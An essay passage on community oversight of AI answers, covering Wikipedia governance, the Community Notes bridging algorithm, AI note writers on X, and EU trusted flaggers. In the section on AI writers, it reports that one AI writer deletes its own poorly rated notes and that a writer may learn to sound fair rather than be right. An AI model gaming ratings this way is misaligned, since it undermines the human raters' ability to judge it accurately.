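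Popularity is weak evidence of legitimacy. A better test is whether the rules can restrain someone powerful. In November 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales objected that the article "Gaza genocide" was not neutral and suggested a different opening. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that editors told him to argue his case with evidence like anyone else. One wrote that Wales "is just an editor. No offense." His fame gave him no power to change the article, whether or not he was right about it.

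English Wikipedia's administrators face a similar check. Since late 2024, an administrator must win a new vote or give up the role if 25 experienced editors sign a petition within a month. Croatian Wikipedia had no similar process during its capture.

### Readers and languages without a community

Most people who read a community's pages never join it. Croatian Wikipedia has averaged 181 active editors a month since 2016, while people read it on about four million devices, or roughly 22,000 per editor. The woman with angina may reach a medical forum through a search engine, read one answer and never return. She can't vote for its moderators and probably doesn't know they exist.

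Some subjects and languages have hardly any moderators. Serbian Wikipedia had more than 704,000 articles and just ten active administrators in 2026, and after the March bans three more administrators asked to give up their powers. Even English Wikipedia fell to a record low of 411 active administrators that spring. A chatbot can answer questions about heart drugs in Bosnian even if no Bosnian-speaking pharmacists have formed a forum. Leaving oversight to existing communities would protect English-speaking programmers much better than patients who speak a smaller language.

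### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), uses volunteer writers and raters instead of moderators. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a source, and other volunteers rate how helpful it is. An algorithm then determines whether X shows the note to everyone under the post, based on agreement between raters who usually disagree. This approach is known as bridging.

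Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model. It predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The last term is the product of the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, and the note's slant, *f*ₙ, which is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency can't explain, and it serves as the note's score. The algorithm is given no information about anyone's politics and infers viewpoints from patterns in past ratings.

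Suppose that 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, that μ is 0.3 and that all raters are equally lenient:

| Note | Raters at +1 who find it helpful | Raters at −1 who find it helpful | Helpful votes overall | Slant (*f*ₙ) | Score (*i*ₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Bridging | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

The one-sided note gets more votes but a lower score, because viewpoint explains much of its support. In the 2022 version a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear, so only the bridging note would appear. The real model also penalises large values, five times as heavily for the score as for the viewpoint terms. It therefore tends to attribute ratings to viewpoint where possible, and to raise a note's score only for support that viewpoint doesn't explain.

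In a Twitter survey from April 2022, people who saw notes the model had chosen were about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw the post alone. The researchers worked for Twitter, but an outside team judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely correct.

Agreement between political opponents is still better evidence that a note is fair than that it is true. People on the left and right could easily share a mistaken belief about beta blockers. A medical version might instead look for agreement between clinicians and patients, who are more likely to notice different faults in an answer.

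### Too slow, and too few ratings

Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, examined 1.8 million Community Notes and found that only 11.5% reached the agreement needed for publication. The most active tenth of contributors wrote 58% of the notes, so contributions are concentrated, as Shaw and Hill found in wikis. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30% of the notes X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared as more ratings came in.

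Raters also find a smaller share of notes helpful in languages with fewer notes. *Community Notes* (2025) reports a share of 10.9% in languages with more than 1,000 notes and 7.3% in languages with between 100 and 999.

Published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, though some very slow cases probably raise that average. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before it got a verdict, which is too long for a patient deciding that night whether to take the next day's tablet. Nearly 88% of health notes never collected enough votes for a verdict.

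### Volunteers who judge AI-written notes

X admitted the first AI note writers in September 2025, which made Community Notes a large test of whether volunteers can oversee AI text. Human raters still decide which notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme, describe the entry rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). A new AI account must submit 50 notes for automated checks. At least 95% must contain working links and at least 98% must pass a test for abusive language, while another model predicts whether people will find the notes helpful. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 later published notes for rating.

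After that, each account's daily limit depends on its score, which is the share of its notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. An account that scores 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may publish 500. This improves on a single trial like Wikipedia's, because an agent that gets worse after approval loses most of its access without anyone having to reopen its case.

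By June 2026, an AI writer built by the programme's own staff was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from humans. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% in about a year, so AI writers extended the programme's coverage.

It is unclear whether AI writes better Community Notes than people do. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But in a field test by Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters approved 13% of one AI's notes and rejected 1.1%, compared with 18% and 4.1% of human notes. The field test's results are hard to interpret because the AI posted later than people did, so its notes received fewer ratings.

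Volunteers have not kept up with the growing number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that people and AI submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, while ratings per note fell by 35%. This implies that the total number of ratings grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). AI writers made notes arrive faster, but R Street Institute found that a note's first verdict still took about six hours, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The programme's AI writer deals with the shortage of ratings partly by deleting its own notes when early ratings are poor, and its notes received only 22% of all ratings.

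Control over what gets written has also become more concentrated. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts wrote half of the visible notes in early May 2026. Volunteers can reject what these accounts write, but the accounts' operators largely choose which posts get a note. The leading AI writer learns from past ratings what people will approve, which may teach it to sound fair as well as to be right. Raters can't always tell whether an answer is right or only sounds good. In one case, clinicians praised warm but deadly answers about drug recovery.

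A company could use the same method for AI answers that many people see, such as a summary at the top of a popular page. It wouldn't work for an answer that only one patient sees, because no crowd would rate it.

### Trusted flaggers in the European Union

The EU relies on certified experts instead of a crowd. Under Article 22 of its Digital Services Act, an organisation can apply to a national regulator to become a "trusted flagger". It must show that it is expert at finding illegal content, is independent of online platforms, and reports carefully, accurately and objectively. Platforms must then give its reports priority and decide on them without undue delay.

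Each trusted flagger must publish a yearly report that lists how many notices it sent to each company, what kinds of content the notices concerned and what the company did. If a flagger sends many inaccurate notices, a platform can take the evidence to the regulator, which can suspend the flagger during an investigation and withdraw its status afterwards.

This gives expert groups a right to a prompt answer, which Reddit's medical moderators lacked in 2025. But the law covers only illegal content, and telling someone to stop a beta blocker is usually legal, however dangerous it is. The platform also makes the final decision. Only organisations can apply, so the moderators of a forum would first have to form one.

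Certification doesn't end arguments about legitimacy either. When Germany's regulator approved the country's first trusted flagger, REspect!, in October 2024, critics accused it of enabling censorship. A similar scheme for flagging dangerous AI answers might attract less suspicion if it covered only a short public list of medical errors, since reviewers would have little opportunity to act on their political views.

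### Safeguards for a community overseer

The pharmacist should publish a reason whenever she removes an AI answer or excludes a topic. One line is enough, such as "advises stopping a beta blocker suddenly", with a link to the drug's leaflet. Stack Exchange keeps its signs of AI use secret so that users can't evade detection, but that concern hardly applies to a company's own AI feature, which has no suspension to avoid.

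An AI won't appeal when a moderator removes its answer, so readers and the company should both be able to. Someone outside the moderator's team should hear the appeal. On Croatian Wikipedia, people who objected to a decision could appeal only to the same group of administrators.

The pharmacist should also disclose her interests, such as a job with a drug company, but not necessarily her name. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users in mainland China over fears that outside groups had infiltrated the community. In Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021), a Foundation staff member warned that outsiders could extort or persecute volunteers whose identities are public and who have access to personal data. A regulator or professional body could confirm the pharmacist's licence and employer privately and publish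 only the conflict of interest.

Term limits would make it harder for a group to entrench itself. However, a forum with only two pharmacists needs both of them, and a term limit could force it to dismiss one every two years. Small communities could instead hold a confirmation vote, so that a good moderator can stay with the members' approval.

Re-reviewing a random sample of decisions can reveal bias that nobody complains about. If one in ten of a moderator's decisions were unjustified, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewers should come from another community and shouldn't see what she decided. Her friends might simply approve everything, and forum members who share a false belief about vaccines would approve decisions based on it.

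Finally, someone outside the community must be able to remove moderators who abuse their power. Croatian Wikipedia needed this for about a decade before it happened. The Serbian bans came with no public explanation, so other editors can't tell which conduct to avoid or whether the decision was fair. Whoever removes a moderator should publish the findings, leaving out private details where someone's safety is at risk. Reddit can already remove moderators, but it could use that power against moderators of a medical community who exclude too many profitable topics from Reddit's AI search. An independent panel should therefore decide disputes about the company's AI.
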